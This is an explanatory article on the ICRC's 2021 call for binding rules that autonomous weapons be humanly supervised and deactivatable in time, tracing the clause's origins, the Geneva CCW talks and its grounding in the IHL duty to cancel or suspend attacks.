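# The Red Cross's 2021 recommendation that humans supervise autonomous weapons and can intervene and deactivate them in time

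## Autonomous weapons, the Red Cross and the talks in Geneva

An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention after a person activates it. Navies and armies have operated a few kinds for decades, mostly to shoot down incoming missiles. In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which states have mandated to protect war victims and promote the law of armed conflict, asked governments to adopt binding rules on such weapons. It recommended that states ban those with unpredictable effects and those that target people, and restrict the rest. The restrictions included a requirement that humans supervise the weapon and can intervene and deactivate it in time. States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 but have not yet agreed on a binding rule.

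### What makes a weapon autonomous

The definition depends on whether a person picks the specific target. The ICRC (2021) explained in simple terms that these are weapons that fire themselves when an object or a person triggers them, at a time and place that the user has not chosen and does not specifically know. After a person starts the process, sensors measure something in the surroundings, and software or a fuse checks the readings against a target profile, which is a generalised signature such as a shape, a heat pattern or a radar return. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper of October 2025, lists heat, light, speed, weight and acoustic signals among the things that can be measured. A profile describes a kind of thing, such as a type of military vehicle moving in a certain direction, and anything that fits it can trigger a strike.

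An autonomous weapon need not use artificial intelligence under this definition, and some are technically crude. The definition excludes many systems that people tend to associate with the phrase, such as drones that navigate by themselves but wait for a human to choose the target, missiles that lock on to a target someone has already picked, and software that only advises a human on targets.

Armed forces have placed remote-controlled "sentry guns" at certain borders and bases. These guns identify human targets on their own, but as far as the ICRC knew in 2021, a person still had to authorise firing. A software upgrade or a change of military doctrine might be enough to remove that step, which would make the gun an autonomous weapon.

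### A ship's gun in automatic mode

The Phalanx is a convenient example because it is old, common and fairly simple. It is a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun, designed to stop missiles and aircraft that have got past a fleet's other defences, and the U.S. Navy first installed it on an aircraft carrier in 1980. According to the Navy's fact sheet *MK 15* (2021), the gun can autonomously search for, detect, evaluate, track and engage targets, then assess whether it has destroyed them.

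Suppose a crew expects a missile attack and activates the gun by setting it to automatic. The radar sweeps the sky, and a computer compares every contact with a target profile. To match the profile, an object must be approaching on a course that could bring it into the ship, at a speed between a lower and an upper limit. When a contact matches, the mount turns, a second antenna tracks the object, and the gun opens fire at 4,500 rounds a minute without anyone pulling a trigger. The magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds of continuous fire.

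When activating the gun's automatic mode, the officer in charge knows what kind of object will trigger it, how far it can shoot and which ships are nearby. The officer doesn't know whether anything will come, or exactly what it would be, when it would arrive or from which direction. So the officer has approved firing at a category of target anywhere within the gun's range for as long as it stays in automatic mode, whereas with a directly controlled gun the officer would have approved one particular shot.

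This ignorance can cause accidents even at sea under missile attack, where few innocent objects fly fast and straight at a warship. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of reflective material that confuses radar-guided missiles. The Phalanx gun on the frigate USS Jarrett, two to three miles away, was in automatic mode and fired a burst at the chaff. The U.S. Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* reports that the Missouri's former executive officer estimated that four rounds struck the battleship. One went through a bulkhead and a guest berth, and nobody was hurt.

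Accounts differ on when the gun fired. The Department of Defense places the burst during an engagement in which a British destroyer shot down a real Iraqi missile. TWZ's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* puts it later that afternoon, after another British ship had seen smoke from a burning oil well and warned that a missile was probably coming. The gun may have malfunctioned, as the Department says, or it may have worked much as its designers intended, since chaff is made to look like a target on radar. Either way, no one aboard the Jarrett had chosen the chaff as a target.

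### Weapons already in use

The best-known autonomous weapons are the guns and missiles that defend warships and military bases against incoming missiles, rockets and mortar rounds. Tanks carry smaller active protection systems that strike incoming munitions at close range. Some loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target to dive into, have autonomous modes for attacking radars and possibly vehicles. Certain missiles and sensor-fused munitions (warheads released over an area that fire when their sensors detect a suitable object) work in a similar way against warships and tanks.

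Mines can be counted as crude autonomous weapons. A landmine has a sensor, such as a pressure plate or tripwire, and a rough target profile, which is anything heavy enough to set it off. The person who laid it does not know who will step on it or in which year. Mines already raise most of the concerns people have about autonomous weapons, and much of the existing law that the ICRC draws on for comparison is about mines.

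Except with mines, militaries have tightly limited how they use these weapons. They mostly aim them at what lawyers call military objectives by nature, which are inherently military objects such as warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian truck that soldiers are using is a military objective only because of that use, and it looks the same to a sensor when a family is driving it. Most autonomous weapons run in autonomous mode only for short periods, many stay in one place, and their users generally keep them to areas without civilians or put up barriers and warning signs.

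The ICRC's most relevant finding for the 2021 recommendation is that almost all autonomous weapons have a human supervising them in real time who can authorise, override, veto or deactivate them as needed. It repeated this in 2025. If this is correct, a requirement of supervision would mostly write down what armed forces already do, so it should be one of the easier things to ask of them. But the evidence is limited, because the ICRC gives no count to support "almost all", and the source it cited in 2025 for the supervised defensive systems is a working paper from 2015. The claim clearly does not apply to mines.

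The use of autonomous weapons may also be changing. The ICRC listed swarms, the integration of AI into targeting and "offensive" loitering munitions among the trends that could loosen the present limits. Campaigners say armed drones able to strike targets independently have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not yet on a wide scale, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

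The ICRC summarised the military advantages that proponents claim for autonomous weapons: faster targeting, closing off an area without posting soldiers there, continuing attacks when the enemy has jammed communications, and operating more unmanned systems with the same number of staff. Each of these makes human supervision harder to some degree. Faster targeting leaves the operator little time to intervene, and the operator may have no way to stop a weapon that works without a radio link.

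Proponents also argue that machines could follow the laws of war better than frightened or tired soldiers do. The ICRC replies that humans use the weapon in either case, so the right comparison is between humans using weapons whose targets they choose and humans using weapons whose targets they don't. It thinks the second kind is always harder to use lawfully, because the user knows less. The ICRC bases this argument on how the weapons function and offers no measured results for either kind.

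### Three rules on attacks

International humanitarian law (IHL) is the law that governs how armed conflicts are fought and protects people who are not, or no longer, fighting. Three of its rules come up constantly in the debate:

- Distinction: attackers must tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and may direct attacks only against combatants and military objectives.
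- Proportionality: nobody may launch an attack if the civilian harm they should expect from it would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate.
- Precautions: those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack must do everything feasible to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm, which includes cancelling or suspending an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

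These rules bind people, not weapons. The officer on the ship has to be satisfied that the requirements of distinction and proportionality will be met when switching to automatic mode, before there is any particular target to judge. In the ICRC's reading, the officer must be satisfied of this for every strike the weapon might make, over the whole area and period in which it is active.

Governments accept that IHL applies to autonomous weapons but disagree about whether it is enough. Russia, the United States and others say existing law is sufficient and oppose a new binding instrument, according to a Reuters report carried by ThePrint. Other states want new rules to close what they see as gaps in accountability.

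### Why states listen to the ICRC

The ICRC, founded in 1863 and based in Geneva, is a private organisation under Swiss law, separate from any government and from the United Nations. But the Geneva Conventions of 1949, which every state has joined, allow its delegates to visit prisoners of war. Journalists often call it the guardian of those conventions, as in NPR's *Killer robots* (2026).

The ICRC's legal work also gives it standing. Its lawyers publish commentaries on the Geneva Conventions, and it produced a large study of customary IHL, the rules that bind states whether or not they have signed a particular treaty. Military lawyers and diplomats use these as reference works. The ICRC's 2025 paper cites the study for most of the rules on attacks, usually alongside Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty. A government that disagrees with the ICRC about autonomous weapons may therefore also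 be disputing the ICRC's earlier account of the law.

Binding rules come from treaties that states join and from the settled practice of states, so the ICRC cannot make law. In 2021 it issued recommendations, and it does not claim that all of them restate existing law. In the 2025 paper, the ICRC acknowledged that states disagree about which limits on autonomous weapons follow from existing rules, and it gave this as a reason for writing new ones.

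### The convention and its expert group

The main forum for writing rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) of 1980. Its full title refers to weapons that may be "excessively injurious" or "have indiscriminate effects". The convention itself mostly contains procedure, and the bans and restrictions are in protocols, which states join separately. Protocol II covers mines and booby-traps, Protocol III covers incendiary weapons, and Protocol IV, from 1995, covers lasers designed to blind people permanently. Such rules could become a further protocol.

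Two of these protocols serve as contrasting precedents. States agreed to ban blinding lasers before anyone had fielded them, and the ICRC counts the ban among the most successful weapons bans for that reason. States restricted landmines in 1980, found the restrictions too weak, and tightened them in 1996. A year later, a large majority of states banned anti-personnel mines altogether in a treaty outside the CCW. Some military powers have not joined that treaty.

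The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. The advantage of this rule is that the major military powers take part and any agreement has their consent. The disadvantage became clear in November 2026, when a conference of the parties extended the talks by two years without committing to a binding treaty. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final document.

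Discussion of autonomous weapons in the CCW began with informal expert meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016. At the end of 2016 the parties agreed to create a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in November 2017. Every CCW party may take part in the group. States outside the convention, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend, as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* explains. The Geneva documents call these weapons "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS.

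The GGE has no power to adopt a treaty. The yearly meeting of CCW parties sets its mandate and calendar, and a larger Review Conference reviews the convention about every five years. For 2026, the yearly meeting gave the group ten days, split between March and late summer. The group's 2023 mandate was to formulate, by consensus, "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which leaves open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The Chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, kept the draft elements in a document called the rolling text and revised it as the talks went on.

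Consensus is therefore needed twice, first when the group agrees its report and again when the parties decide what to do with it. The group failed to agree a substantive report at its 2020 session, which closed in April 2021. The ICRC takes part in the meetings and submits papers. The UN's disarmament office, UNODA, lists an ICRC paper among the five working papers of 2026, along with papers from Egypt and Türkiye. As a party to the convention, Türkiye could have blocked the group's report, but the ICRC could not.

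## What the 2021 recommendation says and where its wording came from

The ICRC published its position on autonomous weapons on 12 May 2021, a few weeks after the expert group's unsuccessful 2020 session closed. Peter Maurer, then ICRC president, presented it to diplomats in an online briefing. A longer background paper gave the reasoning.

### Two bans and four limits

The ICRC recommended that states ban two kinds of autonomous weapon. The first is unpredictable weapons, whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. Its main example was software that works opaquely or changes its own targeting criteria during use, because a commander could not know what would set the weapon off. The second is any autonomous weapon designed or used to apply force against people. The ICRC's ethical reason was that a machine process should not determine who lives or dies. It also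 gave the practical reason that a soldier who surrenders or collapses wounded becomes protected at once, and people surrender in too many ways for a target profile to cover.

For the autonomous weapons that would stay legal, the ICRC asked states to regulate design and use through a combination of four limits:

- Targets: states could, for example, allow only military objectives by nature.
- Duration, area and scale: how long the weapon operates, over how much ground or sea, and how many strikes it can make.
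- Situations of use: states could, for example, allow the weapons only where there are no civilians or civilian objects.
- Human–machine interaction: what people must be able to do while the weapon is active.

On the fourth limit, the ICRC wrote only that states should set requirements, "notably to ensure effective human supervision, and timely intervention and deactivation". It did not define any of these terms in the position or the background paper.

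The second ban would rule out weapons aimed at people, so the supervision clause covers only weapons aimed at objects. Those objects may have people inside. In his speech at the briefing, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*, Maurer named tanks among the targets that could remain permissible.

Maurer also described the kind of accident the ICRC had in mind. Suppose an autonomous weapon's sensor reacts to civilian buses because they are shaped like army transports, and the weapon starts striking every bus over a wide area while the user cannot intervene. Each of the four limits would help at a different point. A stricter target profile might exclude the buses, and a ban on use near civilians would keep the weapon away from bus routes. If both failed, a cap on the area and number of strikes would limit the damage, and a supervisor with a working off switch could end the attack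 after the first bus.

### The clause word by word

The word "notably" introduces the most important examples, so states could add other requirements under the same heading. The ICRC's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a paper on wider military uses of AI, had already included predictable and transparent functioning under that heading.

"Effective" excludes supervision in name only. In the background paper, the ICRC worried that faster weapons, larger numbers of them and greater use of machine learning would leave operators less able to understand the information they receive, consider their choices and act in time. Supervision is presumably effective when operators can still do those things.

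The ICRC worried about users who cannot intervene soon enough to prevent humanitarian consequences and violations of the law, so what counts as "timely" depends on the weapon. An operator who needs half a minute to react could easily be in time with a munition that circles for an hour before it attacks, but a Phalanx gun firing continuously would have emptied its magazine by then.

The word "and" appears twice. The first joins supervision to the ability to act, so it is not enough for a crew to see a mistake on the screen if they cannot stop it, or to have a stop button that nobody is attending to. The second means the ICRC asked for both intervention and deactivation, which are different acts. A ship's officer might veto fire at one friendly aircraft and leave the gun running against missiles, whereas a malfunctioning gun needs to be switched off. When the ICRC listed the developments it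 feared, it wrote of weapons used without supervision, intervention "or" deactivation, so it apparently regarded the loss of any one of them as a problem.

Read literally, the clause requires states to ensure that somebody actually deactivates every weapon. The ICRC must have meant the ability to do so, since the background paper describes present-day weapons as operating with "the option of deactivation". A more serious ambiguity is whether a human has to do the deactivating, because the word "human" appears only before "supervision". A weapon that shuts itself down after ten minutes has been deactivated in some sense, and the sentence doesn't settle whether that would count. The heading, human–machine interaction, suggests that a person has to do it.

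### What the ICRC left open

The ICRC's 2021 recommendation set no time limit for intervention. It also did not say how many weapons one person may supervise at once, or whether the supervisor must be the operator at the console, the commander who ordered the attack or several people with separate tasks. It did not say whether supervision must be constant while the weapon operates or what the exceptions would be, if any, although the ICRC (2019) had asked states both questions in a statement to the GGE.

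The clause has no exception for lost communications. If an enemy jams the radio link to an armed drone in autonomous mode, supervision ends but the drone keeps operating. On a strict reading, armed forces could not use such a weapon wherever they expect jamming, even though operating under jamming is one of the main military reasons for having it. On a more lenient reading, which relies on the word "combination", other limits could perhaps make up for the missing supervisor, for example if the weapon can attack only warships, in a small and empty stretch of sea, for twenty minutes. The ICRC's wording allows both readings, and an army's lawyers would probably prefer the lenient one.

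Some weapons are hard to deactivate even without jamming. The ICRC (2016) noted that communicating with a weapon to deactivate it is particularly difficult under water, and gave the example of encapsulated torpedoes, which lie in place for long periods and can attack autonomously. The 2021 position contains no rule for them.

Some of this vagueness was deliberate. Maurer told the diplomats that all the recommendations would need more detail, and that it was up to states whether to adopt new rules and what exactly to put in them.

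### Why supervision depends on the other limits

The ICRC drew its four limits from restrictions that armed forces already apply. According to the background paper, keeping a weapon to a small area, a short period and a few strikes helps the user anticipate its effects, leaves less time for the situation to change after launch, and makes the weapon easier to supervise. The ICRC said the restrictions on targets, time, space and situations serve partly to preserve a "practical possibility" of intervening.

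An off switch is much more useful on a ship's gun than on a munition that searches hundreds of square kilometres for vehicles over several hours. The gun covers the sky around one vessel, stays within the crew's reach, and reacts to things that are nearly always missiles, so one team can monitor all of it. The munition's supervisor would have to keep track of what is happening around every vehicle it might find, including whether soldiers or a family are inside, until the munition struck or ran out of fuel.

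Supervision also deals with changes that the other limits miss, such as a fishing boat sailing into an area after a commander has checked that it is empty of civilians. The ICRC was concerned that users would fail to notice such changes or be unable to act on them.

A state could therefore adopt only the fourth limit and gain little from it. If a treaty required supervision but allowed weapons to roam over a city for days, operators could not comply.

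Armed forces can hardly call the clause unworkable if they already supervise nearly all their autonomous weapons. The ICRC thought there were humanitarian, legal, ethical and military reasons for the same restrictions. But existing practice exists partly to protect "friendly forces". A navy has a strong motive to watch a gun that might hit its own ships, as the Jarrett's gun did in 1991. It has less reason to watch a weapon far away over enemy territory, so current habits may be a poor guide to how armed forces will treat new kinds of weapon.

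The ICRC expected the habits to weaken. It warned that, without agreed limits, future autonomous weapons might rely more on machine learning, attack people and a greater variety of objects, move over wider areas for longer, make several strikes each and operate in towns. The last item on its list was use without effective supervision, timely intervention or deactivation. Most of the earlier items would make this more likely, because each gives the supervisor more to watch or less time to respond. Commercial developers had already offered versions of the border "sentry gun" that could fire without a person's authorisation. The ICRC was otherwise extrapolating from military interest and investment, and it did not name any armed force that had stopped supervising its weapons.

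### From a risk factor to a minimum requirement

The ICRC first publicly raised concerns about autonomous weapons in 2011, and in 2015 it began urging states to agree on limits. That April it addressed the second meeting of experts in Geneva. The title of its statement, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), includes the question of whether it is morally acceptable for a machine to make life and death decisions.

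The ICRC was using most of the later vocabulary by April 2016. That year it listed eight characteristics that could affect whether an autonomous weapon can be used lawfully, including its task, type of target and movement (ICRC, 2016). The eighth was the "potential for human supervision and intervention to deactivate the weapon system". Intervention then meant only deactivating the weapon, and the ICRC thought it could reduce the risk from a weapon whose effects were hard to predict. It was one consideration for military lawyers, and nobody was yet proposing it as a rule.

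On 7 and 8 June 2018 the ICRC held a round table in Geneva to learn how engineers keep control of civilian machines that act by themselves. The participants were specialists in robotics and AI from universities in nine countries and from the company DeepMind. In a working paper submitted to the CCW parties in November 2018, the ICRC listed "human supervision, intervention and deactivation" as one of three key aspects of human control. The other two were predictability and reliability, and constraints on tasks, targets, environments, time and space. In a press release that month, *Autonomous weapons*, the ICRC called on states to settle what human control means in practice.

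The wording therefore dates from after the round table, but the experts can hardly have invented it, because the ICRC had already used so much of it in 2016. They seem to have mainly contributed a set of comparisons, which the ICRC published in August 2019.

Before that, in a statement to the GGE in March, the ICRC (2019) described the requirement in much more detail than it would in 2021. Operators might have to supervise both the weapon and the target area constantly. They would need a physical or communication link that let them cancel the attack or adjust the weapon's criteria for attacking, and enough time to use it. But the ICRC said users must be able to cancel, suspend or modify attacks only "where feasible". The 2021 wording omits both the link and this qualification, which makes it less specific and, at least on paper, stricter.

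The report on the round table, the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), describes how civilian safety standards deal with the same problem. Under an American standard, an industrial robot must have a hand-operated emergency stop that overrides every other control, cuts power to the moving parts and stays in effect until someone resets it. The robot must also stop automatically if a person enters its enclosure. European rules for large aircraft require a control for each pilot to quickly disengage the autopilot. When California allowed companies to test self-driving cars on public roads with a driver, it required that the driver be able to take over. The ICRC concluded that standards for human control of weapons should be at least as stringent as these.

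The comparison supports the idea that people need a way to stop a dangerous machine, but it is weaker evidence that such a method will work in war. Factory robots work in cages and repeat the same movements all day, and no enemy is trying to disable their emergency stops. The ICRC noted that stopping can be dangerous even in civilian use, since an aircraft cannot halt in mid-air and a self-driving car that brakes suddenly on a busy highway may cause a crash. Engineers therefore add fail-safes, built-in mechanisms that put the machine into a safer state when a human cannot.

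The ICRC submitted the report's summary to the GGE as a working paper dated 20 August 2019. In it, the ICRC called human supervision, intervention and the ability to deactivate "absolute minimum requirements" for countering the unpredictability of autonomous weapons. It also said that the system must be designed to allow meaningful and timely intervention, but that "even that is no panacea", partly because operators tend to trust machines too much.

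The ICRC therefore regarded supervision as a minimum. In the full report, it ranked supervision below having people directly control the selection and attack of targets and leave only functions such as flying to the machine. The ICRC wrote that this would be the most effective answer to unpredictability, but a weapon controlled this way is no longer autonomous. States that want autonomous weapons are left with supervision, and the ICRC doubted that they could use such weapons lawfully outside the narrowest scenarios and simplest environments.

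### The report with SIPRI and its three types of control

The ICRC next worked with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), an independent body that studies arms and disarmament. In June 2019 they held a two-day workshop in Stockholm, where experts discussed invented but realistic uses of autonomous weapons on land, at sea and in the air. A year later, *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020) sorted the possible ways of controlling such weapons into three types.

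Controls on the weapon's parameters limit its targets, its effects, and where and how long it operates, and they include deactivation and fail-safe mechanisms. Controls on the environment use exclusion zones, barriers and warnings to keep civilians away from the weapon. Controls through human–machine interaction let the user supervise the weapon and intervene. Boulanin and colleagues thought nearly every use would need all three types, in proportions that depend on the circumstances.

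The 2021 limits follow this scheme closely. The ICRC split the controls on the weapon into a limit on targets and a limit on duration, area and scale. It turned the controls on the environment into a limit on situations of use, and kept human–machine interaction as the fourth limit.

Boulanin and colleagues listed deactivation under two types of control. They put it with fail-safes among the controls on the weapon, and mentioned it again under interaction, as something a supervising user might do. Both placements make sense, because an engineer has to build the off switch and a person has to be in a position to use it. A fail-safe can work without a supervising user. In their description, the user sets it before launch, and it makes the weapon stop, destroy itself or return if the weapon malfunctions or operates outside its permitted area or time.

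In 2021 the ICRC kept deactivation only under human–machine interaction and did not mention fail-safes. This shortened the clause and emphasized people, but it also removed the best available answer to lost communications. Boulanin and colleagues had concluded that users must plan for an enemy jamming the link and making supervision impossible, and that this risk increases the need for other controls, such as limits on the type of target and a fail-safe.

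According to the 2020 report, supervision might be unnecessary for weapons aimed at objects in some narrow circumstances, where the other two types of control make the user sufficiently certain that no protected person or object is at risk. Weapons aimed at people would probably need strong human involvement every time. The ICRC then recommended banning weapons aimed at people. This left its supervision clause covering only weapons aimed at objects, but the clause did not include the exception that the report had allowed for them.

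This doesn't show that the ICRC changed its mind, because the 2020 report gave the views of its four authors and was not official ICRC policy. Still, one author, Neil Davison, represented the ICRC in the Geneva talks, another had worked there until 2020, and the ICRC named the report among the analyses it based its position on. A state that wants an exception for, say, a torpedo in an empty sea could quote the report.

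The report may also help explain why the 2021 clause contains no figures. Boulanin and colleagues advised that defining criteria for human control in technical detail would be difficult and perhaps counterproductive. They expected rules to work better if they limited the types of weapon and the circumstances of use, and set requirements for supervision and intervention. A rule requiring a ten-second warning before each strike, for example, would suit one generation of weapons but might be useless for the next.

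### From open options to binding law

The substance of the supervision requirement was thus at least two years old in May 2021, but the legal form was new. In March 2019 the ICRC had reviewed the options under discussion in Geneva, including a treaty, a political declaration, a code of conduct and better use of existing law, and had said only that all of them required the same understanding of human control. The 2020 report likewise listed new rules, standards or best practices without recommending one over the others. In 2021 the ICRC said that it had left the question open until then but was now convinced that the limits should be legally binding.

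The ICRC wanted binding rules because existing law left some questions about autonomous weapons unresolved, especially ethical ones, and because such rules would offer certainty and stability. It also feared that without them, new weapons would lead to new practices that could erode the protection the law gives to victims of war. It still saw softer measures, such as technical standards for testing or national moratoria, as useful additions to a treaty.

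The change matters for a clause about supervision because an armed force can drop a good practice when it becomes expensive or slows down an attack, but a force bound by a treaty would break the law by doing so. A binding rule also makes the missing definitions more of a problem. Officers can follow a general policy of effective supervision without knowing its exact limits, but a court or an investigator would have to decide who should have been watching and how quickly they should have acted.

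Early reactions mostly left out the clause. Human Rights Watch (2021) presented the position as a call to ban fully autonomous weapons, and *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by the campaign group Article 36, listed the two prohibitions and then "other regulations". In August 2026 Maurer's successor as president, Mirjana Spoljaric, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, were again calling for a binding agreement, according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

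## The legal argument: the duty to cancel or suspend an attack

Most states have accepted the rule that attackers must call off an attack once they realise it would be unlawful. In its October 2025 paper, the ICRC bases its legal case for supervision on this rule, reasoning that if the law obliges people to stop some attacks, they need weapons they can stop.

### The treaty rule and its customary version

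Article 57 of Additional Protocol I lists the precautions attackers must take. Before an attack, those who plan or decide on it must, among other things, do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm.

Under Article 57(2)(b), "an attack shall be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent" that the target is not military, that it has special protection (as dams and nuclear power stations do), or that the civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Attackers can suspend an attack by waiting, for example until a bus has driven past a radar station, or cancel it by giving it up altogether.

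The drafters worded this rule more strictly than the ones before it, without limiting it to what is feasible. They also did not name the people it binds, so read literally it covers everyone from commanders to gunners. Rule 19 in the ICRC's study of customary law is less strict, because it requires each party to a conflict to do "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend such an attack.

The customary rule matters because several military powers have not joined the treaty, and only custom can bind them to the duty. The encyclopedia entry *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* lists 175 parties as of June 2025. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed the protocol but never ratified it, and Israel, India and Türkiye never signed. The ICRC's study also lists Rule 19 as applying in civil wars.

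The treaty rule also mainly concerns harm on land. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, in line with the other rules that govern such fighting. Article 57(2)(b) therefore supports supervising a ship's gun over open water less strongly than supervising a munition over a town, although the wording of Rule 19 has no such limit.

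Governments mostly agree on what "feasible" means. By the ICRC's definition, a precaution is feasible if it is practicable in the situation people face when they act, with military needs weighed as well as humanitarian ones. States wrote the same definition into the CCW's protocols on mines and incendiary weapons. The United Kingdom also used it in its declarations on ratifying Additional Protocol I in January 1998, which the ICRC's journal printed in *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom* (1998). But the definition doesn't specify for whom something must be practicable, or when, and most of the difficulty with autonomous weapons comes from those two questions.

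### From the duty to the off switch

The ICRC first argues that precautions continue after launch. Commanders need up-to-date information until the attack begins and, as far as feasible, while it is going on. The instructions they give beforehand are not enough. The ICRC cites the duty to cancel as evidence, since that duty would have no purpose if the judgement before launch were final.

Applying this duty to an autonomous weapon requires knowing when its attack begins. Lawyers disagree about whether that is when a person activates the weapon or only when some object triggers a strike. The ICRC takes the first view, and treats each selection and striking of a target as a separate attack that starts at activation. One of its reasons is that the 1996 protocol on mines applies several of the rules on attacks from the moment someone lays the mine. People may have hours to suspend an attack that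 starts at activation, but they might have only a second if it runs from trigger to impact.

The duty to cancel or suspend an attack, like the other rules on attacks, belongs to people. The ICRC argues that a human always decides to launch, in reply to some proponents of autonomous weapons who describe the machine as making a decision. Software may do technical tasks such as measuring a vehicle's shape, but a person still has to judge whether the vehicle is a military objective and whether the software is good enough for the attack to be lawful. Governments have accepted much of this. In 2019 the GGE affirmed that human judgement is essential to using these weapons lawfully, but it did not specify in that sentence whether the judgement has to continue once the weapon is active.

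Because a person has to approve an autonomous weapon's strikes in advance, the ICRC sees a significant risk that circumstances will change and make the approval outdated before the weapon strikes, particularly in and near cities.

The ICRC concludes that designers must build autonomous weapons so that the user can monitor and assess the circumstances, intervene, and deactivate the weapon in time. The requirement applies to design because an officer who discovers a mistake during an attack cannot add a radio link then. For weapons that do not allow the user to supervise and intervene, the ICRC asks for a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes them automatically.

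The ICRC also claims that a technical feature such as self-deactivation, in which an essential part like a battery runs out, does not by itself satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. It adds that users cannot excuse a missing precaution on the grounds that their autonomous weapon strikes too fast for anyone to intervene or makes it impossible to warn civilians. If another weapon would have let a human intervene before the strike, and using it was feasible, the law "may require" the user to choose it, even if it is not autonomous. The same applies to a choice between two autonomous weapons when only one has an off switch that works quickly.

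### A truck that changes passengers

Suppose, as in one of the ICRC's examples, that an army has requisitioned civilian trucks to carry soldiers to the front, and the trucks are military objectives only while they are used this way. An enemy commander activates a loitering munition over the road, with a target profile that matches this type of truck, when one of the trucks is full of soldiers. Ten minutes later the soldiers have got out and the truck is driving families away from the fighting, but it still matches the profile.

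If the munition sends video to an operator who sees the families climb in, the duty to cancel clearly applies. The operator knows the truck is no longer a military objective and has to veto the strike or deactivate the munition.

Now suppose the munition has no radio link, but a scout phones the commander to report the families. The commander knows that the attack has become unlawful but cannot stop it. On a literal reading of the treaty, the commander is violating Article 57(2)(b). Rule 19 requires only what is feasible, so the commander has complied with it. If the commander made a mistake, it was choosing this munition at ten o'clock, perhaps when one that could be stopped was available in the depot.

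Without a link or a scout, the change does not become apparent to anyone, so the munition kills the same families without anybody breaking the duty to cancel. A lawyer would again have to go back to ten o'clock, this time to ask whether the commander should have foreseen the change. The ICRC would probably say yes. It considers activating an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle to be an indiscriminate attack if one could reasonably expect civilian vehicles in the area to trigger it. The commander knew that the trucks were civilian ones and that families might be using others like them.

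A limited battery life would save the families only by luck, because the battery runs down at the same rate whoever is in the truck. The weapon would shut down in time with an eight-minute battery but too late with a thirty-minute one. This is the practical reason for the ICRC's claim that self-deactivation is not enough by itself.

The ICRC's proposed treaty would prohibit this attack anyway, because it would allow only military objectives by nature as targets. Supervisors would then mostly watch for civilians who come too close to a lawful target. A tank parked beside a bus queue is still a military objective, but striking it there may cause excessive civilian harm.

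### When a mistake becomes apparent, and who can act on it

The version of the example with no link and no scout points to a weakness in the ICRC's argument. Taken alone, the duty to cancel gives attackers a reason not to monitor their attacks, because it applies only if the problem "becomes apparent". An army that fits no cameras and posts no observers will seldom have to cancel anything.

The ICRC answers that attackers have other duties alongside the duty to cancel or suspend an attack. They must take constant care to spare civilians and do everything feasible to get the information they need, including during the attack. An army that deliberately kept itself ignorant would break these duties before the question of cancelling came up. This is a good answer to deliberate ignorance, but it is less convincing for a small munition that has no camera because one would be too heavy or expensive,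 since what an operator can feasibly find out depends partly on the equipment.

The British declarations could leave nobody responsible for cancelling an autonomous weapon's attack. According to *Ratification of the Additional Protocols by the United Kingdom*, the United Kingdom accepts the duty to cancel only for people with the "authority and practical possibility" to cancel or suspend the attack. It also declared that commanders have to decide on the basis of the information reasonably available to them at the time. Both statements are sensible for ordinary warfare, where nobody would blame a rifleman for failing to stop an air raid. With an autonomous weapon, however, the operator may see civilians but lack the authority to intervene, while the officer with the authority is looking at another screen. If the weapon has no communications link, nobody can cancel the attack.

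The ICRC avoids this problem by assessing feasibility when the user chooses the weapon, and by counting precautions that would have been feasible with a different one. Much of the dispute depends on this approach. It has a solid basis in the treaty, because Article 57(2)(a) expressly requires feasible precautions in the choice of weapons. It would also be odd if an army could escape the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon that makes cancelling impossible.

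But the alternative must also be feasible, and military considerations count in judging this. A crew aiming by hand at an incoming missile would probably be too slow to save the ship. If the enemy jams radio signals, a munition that depends on a radio link might not work at all. The ICRC also refers to a choice among the weapons "that would be available", so the duty does not obviously require a state to buy stoppable ones. A commander who has only unstoppable munitions may have to use another method or call off the attack, but Article 57 does little to regulate which munitions the ministry buys.

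Even a supervisor with full information and authority needs to know which military advantage to weigh against the expected civilian harm. The United Kingdom declared that the military advantage of an attack means the advantage of the whole attack, not of isolated parts. The ICRC lists nine other states with this view, as well as the American military's law of war manual. Suppose a commander sends ten loitering munitions against the radars of an air-defence system, and one radar is next to a crowded market. Destroying that radar alone might not justify the expected deaths, but opening the airspace to the commander's aircraft might. The ICRC would let the commander count this wider advantage because the strikes serve a single purpose, but it would not allow this for unrelated strikes that merely come from the same weapon during the same hour.

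### Shells, bombs and missiles

Artillery shells, unguided bombs and many missiles cannot be recalled once they are fired or dropped. Armies use all of these lawfully, and hardly anyone would read Article 57(2)(b) as a ban on artillery. So the duty to cancel cannot mean that people must be able to stop every weapon until impact. It presumably means that they must stop what they still can, for instance by not firing the next round.

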